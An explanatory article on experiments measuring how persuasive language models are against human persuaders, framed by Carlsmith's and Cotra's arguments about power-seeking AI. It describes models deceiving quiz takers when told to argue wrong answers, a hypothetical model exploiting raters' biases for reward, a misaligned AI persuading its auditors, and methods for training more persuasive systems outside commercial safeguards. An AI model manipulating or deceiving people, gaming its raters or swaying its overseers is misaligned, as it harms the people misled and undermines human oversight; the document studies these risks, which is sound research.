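# AI persuasion as evidence that social knowledge learned from text becomes real influence

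## The argument from persuasion to power

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the conversation is usually typed. To measure persuasion, experimenters ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, let them talk to the model, and ask again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the best models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers by this measure.

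The result interests people who worry about AI and power because the skill seems to come from text, which is where a language model learns most of what it knows about people. If text is enough to produce an expert persuader, it may also be enough to produce an expert negotiator, political strategist or blackmailer. In that case, learning from text could lead quickly to real influence over the world. That conclusion takes several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

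### What a model reads, and what happens afterwards

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of writing. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. No one labels what a text is about or which parts of it matter.

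Language models are trained on collections of text that often run to hundreds of billions of words or more, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models. Much of what people write is about influencing other people. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* and Machiavelli's *The Prince* are free online, along with sales advice, campaign memoirs, court reports of fraud, forum threads about controlling partners, and histories of coups and coalitions. The web also contains actual attempts to persuade, such as speeches, adverts, charity appeals, and long arguments between strangers in which one of them occasionally concedes. Representing what the speaker wants and what the other person already believes helps a model predict the next line of such an argument.

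Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers first train it to imitate good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Human raters often decide which answers are better, so this training can make the model more persuasive by giving it practice at winning approval. *Lies, Damned Lies* argues that vast knowledge of how people use language, plus later training on how they react to it, makes it "plausible" that models are, or could become, powerful persuaders. The experiments use commercial models that have been through both stages, so a persuasive result does not by itself show how much of the skill came from pretraining on text.

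### Carlsmith's three properties

The link to power comes from a different literature. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) considers which AI systems to take seriously as a threat to human control. He defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, which would include money, computing hardware or a loyal following. The systems he worries about have three properties.

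Carlsmith calls the first of them advanced capabilities. A system has these if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and "social persuasion/manipulation". (Nick Bostrom had put social manipulation on a similar list in 2014.) Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise. He deliberately sets it low enough to include systems that might not be dangerous on their own, and he notes that the power a skill brings can shift as society changes. But he also requires that the system be able to automate the task more or less fully, and persuading survey volunteers in typed conversations is some way short of automating all the persuasion in a country.

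Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's central example is a person who works out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then makes the trip. A system can do this kind of planning without long-term aims or a robot body, and even a program that only answers questions could qualify. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not.

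AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, however, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A planner is strategically aware if the models it plans with represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it resisted being switched off or got more computing power, and whether it would use the same understanding when making plans.

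Pretraining bears most directly on strategic awareness. Carlsmith remarks that training a system on large bodies of internet text seems "ill-suited" to limiting what it understands of its strategic situation, and that a sophisticated system might infer a strategically important fact from another that looked harmless. In a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), he distinguishes general information about the world from self-locating information. General information, including how developers train AI, is plentiful in the training data and hard to withhold from a model that can draw inferences. A model is less certain to learn from text that it is a particular system in a particular laboratory at a particular time. In a joking footnote, Carlsmith tells any model currently predicting the text that it is in training at OpenAI, then admits that he made this up and that the model might belong to Google.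 He still expects advanced systems to acquire self-locating knowledge by default, largely because assistants that act for a user need to know where they are and what is going on.

Carlsmith's 2021 report makes two qualifications that limit what can be concluded from a model's knowledge. First, the model has to use that knowledge in making plans. Carlsmith says that even a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a sophisticated picture of the world would not qualify unless it planned with that picture. Second, writing out a plan does not by itself count as planning. If someone types "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" and the model continues with one, it has generated a plan without choosing its words to promote any objective. Carlsmith concedes that a model's outputs need not reveal whether planning lies behind them. The same doubt applies to a persuasive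 conversation, where the model may be planning to change someone's mind or may be producing, one message at a time, what a persuasive writer would say next.

### The inference in five steps

Written out in full, the reasoning from the persuasion experiments to a worry about power goes like this:

1. Language models learn social knowledge from text.
2. They can use that knowledge to change people's minds.
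3. People whose minds have changed act differently.
4. Enough of those acts, or acts by the right people, add up to power.
5. What holds for persuasion holds for other routes to power.

The list is reconstructed from several writers, none of whom states all of it. *Lies, Damned Lies* presents the step from text to changed minds as a plausible hypothesis. The step from changed minds to actions needs experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues test a small part of it with charitable donations. They also assert the link to power, writing that in elections, lobbying and fundraising, victory and resources go to whoever can out-persuade their rivals. Anna Gausen, in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, points to a narrower path, in which getting a person to do something can be one step in a larger failure, such as the theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the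 model) or a loss of control over it. Here the persuader needs the one employee with the right access, and a shift of a few points in average opinion would matter little.

None of these works is a real source for extending the argument to other routes to power. Carlsmith lists persuasion with strategy and hacking because they all confer power. That is no reason to think a system good at one will be good at the rest, and he warns in general against inferring a system's abilities from the tasks it performs. The best reason for the extension is that these abilities share a cause, since the same pretraining covers military history and company accounts as well as rhetoric.

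The number of steps in the argument also matters. A reader who gave each step an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps were true, would give the first four together about 41 percent and all five about 33 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but a reader can find every step likely and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

The closest published version of the inference is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex first by prediction, then by imitation of humans, then by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Her account of the first stage explains how social knowledge could come from text. A model can predict one narrow kind of writing well by memorising it, and many kinds passably by using crude statistics. Neither method achieves very high accuracy across many genres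 at once, so training for that accuracy pushes the model towards deeper principles, among them "intuitive psychology", which it can then use in situations it never met in training. During reinforcement learning, Alex also learns the psychology of the particular people who rate its work, including their biases, and learns that exploiting those biases sometimes earns more reward than honesty.

Cotra says that telling evaluators what they want to hear need not amount to an existential threat, since students, advertisers and politicians manipulate people this way all the time. In her story, Alex gains power because Magma sets huge numbers of its copies to work on research and development, and technology then advances faster than people can follow. She also assumes, for the sake of argument, that Magma races ahead with only basic safety measures and that its training method keeps working at much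 larger scale. So she supports the claim that a model learns psychology through prediction and can use it on people, but Alex learns much of its skill with people from their feedback and gains its power through scientific research rather than persuasion.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes calls persuasion a natural and profitable use of AI models that is easy to train for, but gives a reason to doubt that it can become very effective. Evolution should not have left humans easy for an untrusted party to manipulate, because ancestors whom any stranger could steer would have fared badly. Barnes still thinks it plausible that progress in generating text and video could make short persuasive encounters much more effective. Her evolutionary argument applies more to trickery than to good reasons, because ancestors who ignored every good reason would also have fared badly.

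### Manipulation and know-how

That difference is the one between manipulation and other persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion has open goals and offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. Coercion works differently, by restricting what a person can choose. Carlsmith's term "persuasion/manipulation" covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, which is reasonable if power is the only concern, because a vote counts the same however the campaigner won it. But the distinction matters for interpreting the experiments. Hackenburg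 and colleagues told their models to persuade by supplying information, which is rational persuasion in form, whether or not the particular claims were true, so the models' success is weak evidence that they can bypass people's judgement. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of a model's manipulative moves did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

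In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player teaching a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The pupil may memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he has to see when each maxim applies, and a further maxim about applying maxims would raise the same problem. A model could likewise store the whole of Aristotle's *Rhetoric* and still fail to persuade. But the distinction is less clear when language models write, because pretraining makes them produce text as well as absorb it. A model that can predict a persuasive letter word by word is already close to being able to write one, so prediction is direct practice in written persuasion. Text about running a company or a siege mostly describes work done outside the text, which is one reason to hesitate before extending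 the result on persuasion to other routes to power.

### Whose goal it is

A persuasion experiment might show that a model has social knowledge, that it can apply the knowledge to a live person, or that it would do so for ends of its own. In practice, these do not always occur together. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that models trained on internet text can describe AI systems at length, and predicts that models will come to use that information consistently without being prompted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), on research into AI "scheming", similarly distinguishes between a model knowing in general how developers evaluate models and exploiting that knowledge when it is being evaluated itself.

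When strangers change their minds after talking to a model, that is good evidence of applied skill and some evidence of the knowledge behind it. It cannot be evidence that the model has goals of its own, because the researchers supply the goal. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the policy position to argue for and chose a strategy that earlier work had found most effective. In their donation experiment, they also named the charity. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal too, but came a little closer to testing its own tendencies by running two versions of their test. In one, they told the model to use specified manipulative techniques. In the other, they did not direct it to use those techniques and told it not to deceive, so this version can show which methods a model picks when it has some choice.

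Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, found it easy to get leading models to try to persuade people of harmful beliefs or to commit illegal acts, simply by asking. This failure to refuse is worrying, but it does not show that the models have aims of their own. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists capability, the consistent pursuit of goals, awareness of being an AI system and misaligned goals as separate claims, each in need of its own support. To test whether a model has its own aims, a researcher would have to give it no persuasive task and see whether it tried to persuade people anyway.

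A model that pursues someone else's goal can still give that person power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might concentrate among the campaigns, companies and states best able to deploy persuasive AI, or among developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. Neither outcome requires the model to have goals of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that an AI system with misaligned objectives could persuade the people auditing it. Making that case requires evidence about the model's own goals, which is missing.

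## AI measured against human persuaders

Researchers can test the step from social knowledge to changed minds more directly than any other step in the argument. They give a model and a person the same task and the same kind of listener, then compare how much the listeners' opinions change. In 2024 the best models were about as persuasive as ordinary people, and by 2026 they were more persuasive than trained and well-paid people.

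### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg and colleagues used the usual design. A participant answers three questions about a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average measures agreement. Software then randomly assigns the participant a conversation partner: an AI model instructed to argue for the statement, a person with the same task, or an AI model that chats about a neutral, non-political subject. The two exchange typed messages for up to ten turns (one message from the participant and one reply per turn), and the participant then answers the same three questions again.

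The neutral chat is the control. Ratings drift between the first and second answers even when no one has argued for anything, because people answer carelessly or have second thoughts. Subtracting the control group's drift leaves the persuasive effect, in percentage points. In an example with invented figures close in size to real ones, three groups start with an average agreement of 42 with a statement.

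| Conversation partner | Before | After | Change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arguing for the statement | 42 | 56 | +14 | 13 |
| Person arguing for the statement | 42 | 51 | +9 | 8 |
| AI chatting about something neutral | 42 | 43 | +1 | (control) |

The AI's lead is 13 − 8, or 5 points. The drift cancels out in that subtraction, so the control shows whether either persuader moved anyone but says little about which moved people more. A neutral chat also cannot account for people's wish to please the researcher, since only those who have heard an argument know which answer would please. But that wish should affect both persuaders' listeners equally, so it does not easily explain the AI's lead.

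Groups rarely start with exactly the same average rating, so Hackenburg and colleagues fit an equation that predicts each person's second rating from their first rating, the policy issue, the number of conversations they have already had, and the type of partner. The persuasive effect is the difference in predicted second rating between types of partner when the other factors are held constant. Many persuaders and listeners took part more than once, so the equation also accounts for some persuaders being better than others and some listeners giving higher ratings than others.

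An average effect of 5 points might mean that everyone moved by 5 points or that a tenth of them moved by 50, so it should not be read as the percentage of people who changed sides. Other experimenters use a seven-point scale, count supporters, or record answers to a quiz, so points are often not comparable across studies.

### Rough parity, up to about 2025

In 2024 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a simple version of the test using single written arguments instead of conversations. They chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims for each. Members of the public and Anthropic's models wrote arguments for these claims. The human arguments were about 250 words long, and the most persuasive human author received a bonus. Readers rated a claim from 1 to 7, read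 one argument for it, and rated it again. As a control, some readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings.

Most readers of the real arguments moved by one point or not at all. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was small enough that it could be due to chance. This does not show that the two were equally persuasive. The human writers were not experts, so they were easier to match, but the model had no chance to answer readers' objections. The trend across models was more informative than the comparison with humans. Among both the smaller and the larger models, each new generation of Claude scored higher than the one before.

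*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) also found a near draw, against stronger opponents. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, argued 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters, and five raters judged an anonymised transcript of each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants on average score. Raters put it ahead of the humans on clarity and confidence, but level with them on convincingness and evidence. Persuading judges that you won a debate is different from changing a listener's mind, though the raters' own views did tend to shift towards whichever side they thought had won.

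Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. To compare results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the pooled value would be half a point and the top of the interval a little over two points.

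The individual results varied far more than that average suggests. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of this variation reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. The AI model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the topic together accounted for about 82 percent of the real variation, though none made a statistically significant difference when analyzed alone. In the combined analysis, AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

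In the same analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out as more persuasive than the GPT-4 models that replaced them, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that an equation with six fitted numbers can closely match 12 results without identifying any real causes. It is plausible that conversation makes a model more persuasive, since the model can respond to what the listener says, but 12 results are too few to establish this.

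"Roughly as persuasive as humans" was therefore a fair description of models up to about 2025, but it should not be applied to later ones. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025. The newest model in their collection was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old.

### A quiz with money at stake

One of those seven studies had found AI ahead. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (often cited as Schoenegger et al.), compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in an online quiz. In the main experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions, a mix of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Claude or a person. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions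 to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer, and the most accurate quiz takers won bonuses.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human. Because that answer was picked at random, a quiz taker who ignored the persuader would still have chosen it about half the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude shifted choices by about 17.5 percentage points and humans by about 10.

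Most of Claude's advantage came from deception. When the assigned answer was right, quiz takers chose it 88.6 percent of the time with Claude and 85.1 percent with a human persuader. That difference was no longer statistically significant after Liu and colleagues removed the questions that almost everyone already got right. When the assigned answer was wrong, Claude succeeded 45.7 percent of the time and human persuaders 35.4 percent. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. That fell to 62.4 percent when a person argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1 percent when Claude did.

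Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans' influence stayed steady. Liu and colleagues attribute this to quiz takers learning not to trust a source that was so often wrong. An experiment with one conversation on each issue would not detect this decline. Trivia answers are also easier to change than political opinions, since few people have much invested in trivia.

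### Laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers

Because paying people to persuade does not make them good at it, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for human persuaders with both proven skill and a reason to try, and compared them with models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Study 1 tested three groups of people, and Study 3 tested a fourth. All argued for positions from the same list of ten on UK policy, and their listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

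The 132 random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. To find more persuasive laypeople, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament over three weeks in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade strangers. They invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, and they chose the positions that everyone argued for. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

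| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; top prizes of £250 to £1,000; about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
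| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Skill and preparation helped. The debaters moved people almost twice as far as the random laypeople did, a difference of 3.6 points, but the AI was another 4.6 points ahead of the debaters. Debaters earned a bonus of £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. A debater who equalled the AI would have averaged £15, but the debaters averaged about £8.50.

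Hackenburg and colleagues also report the AI's lead over the debaters as 6.0 points. The 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with the pooled average of all unconstrained AI conversations in Studies 1 to 3. The 6.0-point figure compares them only with the AI in Study 1, which talked to people from the same pool during the same period. The difference implies that the AI did somewhat better in Study 1 than across all three studies. The pooled figure uses more data, but the Study 1 figure is the fairer comparison because listeners were randomly assigned to a debater or the AI.

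Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in Studies 1 and 2, since a few people could be much more persuasive than the average. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters returned for Study 2 after coaching and were counted twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 points across the two studies.

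Most persuaders held only a modest number of conversations, so a few receptive listeners could make anyone look unusually persuasive. The main method therefore pulls each person's estimated persuasiveness towards the group average, which could also hide someone who really is exceptional. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI by the usual test. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have passed that test by chance. It is therefore unlikely that these groups contained many people who could match the AI, but the result doesn't rule out a rare exception elsewhere.

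The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed with the statement and smaller among those who knew more about the subject. Of the people who began opposed, 48 percent ended up in support after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

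The conditions favoured the AI in some respects. Its instructions gave it a proven strategy, while the people in Study 1 had no feedback on how well they were doing. In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the returning debaters about eight hours of coaching, showing them the AI's instructions and their own results, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The chat window handicapped people more. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

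Typed conversation is also the format that language models handle best. A canvasser who is used to meeting people can't use their voice or facial expressions, so the result may not hold in a courtroom or on a doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some evidence against a large reversal, since recent studies have found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive in video than in text. But their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and a friend or a family doctor starts with trust that no one in these experiments had. The listeners were paid volunteers, many of whom took part several times. The experiments also included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

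Newer models probably explain only part of the move from parity to a clear lead. Durmus and colleagues tested single messages, while Hackenburg and colleagues used live conversations and a strategy already known to work. One of the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested, ChatGPT-4o, dates from 2024, so some of the skill may have existed before anyone tested for it in the right way.

### Comparison with campaign advertising

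Campaign advertisements are another useful yardstick. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans about their voting intentions before the 2024 presential election, then had each exchange three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, or about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement by the same yardstick.

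In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Americans may have had firmer opinions about Harris and Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

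Lin and colleagues took their advertising figures from earlier experiments, with different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, criticised such indirect comparisons and made a direct one in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee that US state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. An earlier experiment of the same kind, with an older model, had found no significant difference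 between AI and human persuasion.

That is the only direct comparison with an advertisement in the two experiments. Chen and colleagues had planned another, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used a result from the earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, and put the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points and the chatbots' at 13.6. Their second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether the lead over advertising had grown.

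Even the direct comparison reflects differences in time and format as well as any difference in skill. The advertisement lasted a minute at most and was the same for everyone. The typical chatbot conversation lasted seven turns, in which the model wrote 614 words and could respond to what the participant said. A human campaigner with the same time and chance to reply might also have beaten the advertisement.

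## How training and instructions produce the skill

The models that out-persuaded champion debaters had been pretrained, post-trained and given instructions on how to argue, and their skill could have come from any of these. If most of it came from text, that supports the first step of the argument, that models learn social knowledge from text. But text explains less than it seems to if the skill came from later training on human reactions or from a paragraph of good advice in the instructions.

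Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied all three in the largest experiment on this question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three studies in which British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They report 76,977 participants, but many people joined more than one study, so there were 42,357 different people. They measured the same persuasive effect as in the 2026 comparison with human experts, which Hackenburg also led. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

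Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also checked whether the models' arguments were true. They had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's.

### Holding post-training constant

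The effect of pretraining is hard to measure in commercial models, because each developer post-trains its models differently and keeps the details secret. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues therefore started with ten models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families that had only been pretrained. They gave all ten the same brief post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion, so differences in persuasive effect between them should come from pretraining.

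| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pretraining text (trillions of tokens) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 | 72 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 15 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 15 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 15 | 8.7 |

The researchers define a model's scale as its compute, the number of calculations that went into pretraining. Multiplying the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, by the amount of text gives a rough guide to compute. Across the ten models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points (95 percent interval 1.42 to 2.25). Adding the commercial models lowered the figure to 1.59. Either way, the gains are steady, but a second gain of the same size takes a hundred times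 the original compute and a third takes a thousand times.

Among the commercial models alone, the gain per tenfold increase in compute was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there was no reliable trend. This is weak evidence against an effect of scale, because the group was small, the models differed in post-training, and outsiders can only estimate their training compute. The manuscript contains two estimates for GPT-4o, one four times the other.

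The effect of post-training is clearer when comparing models with the same pretraining. Alibaba's chat version of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a persuasive effect of 8.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the version with the researchers' generic training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues treat the two GPT-4o versions as equal in scale and attribute the difference to post-training, though they could not observe what OpenAI had changed.

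They then extended the trend line beyond the largest existing models. It predicts another 1.59 points from ten times the compute and 3.19 points from a hundred times, both less than OpenAI had gained in seven months by revising GPT-4o. They conclude that new post-training methods are more likely than scale to make the next models more persuasive.

### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI's revision of GPT-4o presumably had many aims. To see what post-training could do when persuasion was the only aim, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. It worked like this:

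1. They took 56,283 conversations from their first study, each with a record of the person's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial versions: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which discouraged it from memorising the examples.
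4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies to each message. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model itself learned nothing from this. It could have produced every reply it sent without the reward model, which only made the better replies more frequent.

The reward model raised the persuasiveness of the two Llama models tested by an average of 2.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 5.9 to 9.0, or 51 percent, which matches the headline claim that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". The 405-billion-parameter model went from 7.6 to 9.8, or 28 percent. Commercial models gained an average of only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies are more alike, which gives the reward model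 less to choose from. They also think a better version could produce larger gains, because theirs chose only among replies written under the same instruction and so could not switch strategy.

With the reward model's help, the small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues take this as a warning that people with modest resources could build a highly persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The warning needs a qualification, because the reward model that picked the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

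They also trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 conversations in which people had changed their views more than expected from their starting opinions and backgrounds. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with written messages shown to 835 people. Further training on persuasive arguments increased a small Llama model's persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization, a later stage that trains the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments, added no significant gain (0.03 standard deviations), perhaps because it reused the same data.

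Training a model to copy successful conversations may or may not help, because the model also copies the many parts that had nothing to do with their success. The reward model was more useful because it compared replies to the same person at the same moment.

### What the researchers told the models to do

Instructing a model takes almost no effort compared with training it. In each conversation, the persuading model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as it could, and it produced an average effect of 8.3 points. The other seven described a strategy or a choice of strategies.

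| Instruction | Difference from the plain instruction, in points |
|---|---|
| Information: offer facts and evidence, especially ones the listener is unlikely to know | +2.3 |
| Free choice: use any mixture of the other strategies | +1.4 |
| Debate: give many different arguments and rebut objections | +1.3 |
| Social norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 |
| Storytelling: tell vivid stories about particular people | 0.0 |
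| Moral reframing: connect the position to the listener's moral values | −0.8 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.5 |

The information instruction raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, which is the 27 percent increase that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report for prompting. It was the most effective instruction in three of the four sets of conversations. The debate instruction did slightly better in the other set, which covered only ten issues.

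The more surprising result is that moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques from persuasion research, did worse in these conversations than no advice. Researchers developed both for people with firm political identities, on the theory that such people resist facts and respond better when a persuader engages with their values or listens to them first.

The techniques may have worked less well because the models carried them out badly. To check, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations. Each strategy scored highest where the instructions had called for it, though no human confirmed the grades. A model can also follow the steps of deep canvassing without getting the benefit, if people do not feel that a machine has listened to them. Asking questions also leaves less time for argument, since a model that spends three turns of a seven-turn conversation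 drawing out someone's views has four left to make its case. The researchers therefore claim only that these techniques worked less well for these models, and leave open how well they work when people use them.

The free-choice result is more direct evidence of what the models had learned. That instruction described all the strategies, including information, and left the model to pick the strongest. A model that understood what changes minds should have relied heavily on information and done about as well as one told to use it. The free-choice instruction produced a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the information instruction. The models could carry out the best strategy but did not reliably choose it, much as Ryle's chess pupil could recite a maxim without seeing when to apply it.

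How much an instruction helped also depended on the model. In the third study, the information instruction raised GPT-4.5's persuasive effect from 10.5 points to 15.5, but raised that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from 8.5 to only 10.4. GPT-4.5 also made far more checkable claims when told to use information. Across the strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

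Telling the model about its listener made much less difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried putting the person's opinion and reasons into the instructions, training on conversations that included such details, and giving the details to the reward model. Some versions added age, education, party and other background. The average gain from personalization was 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no version gained a full point.

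The main gains, side by side, look like this:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, with identical post-training | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's revision of GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information instruction instead of the plain one | 2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
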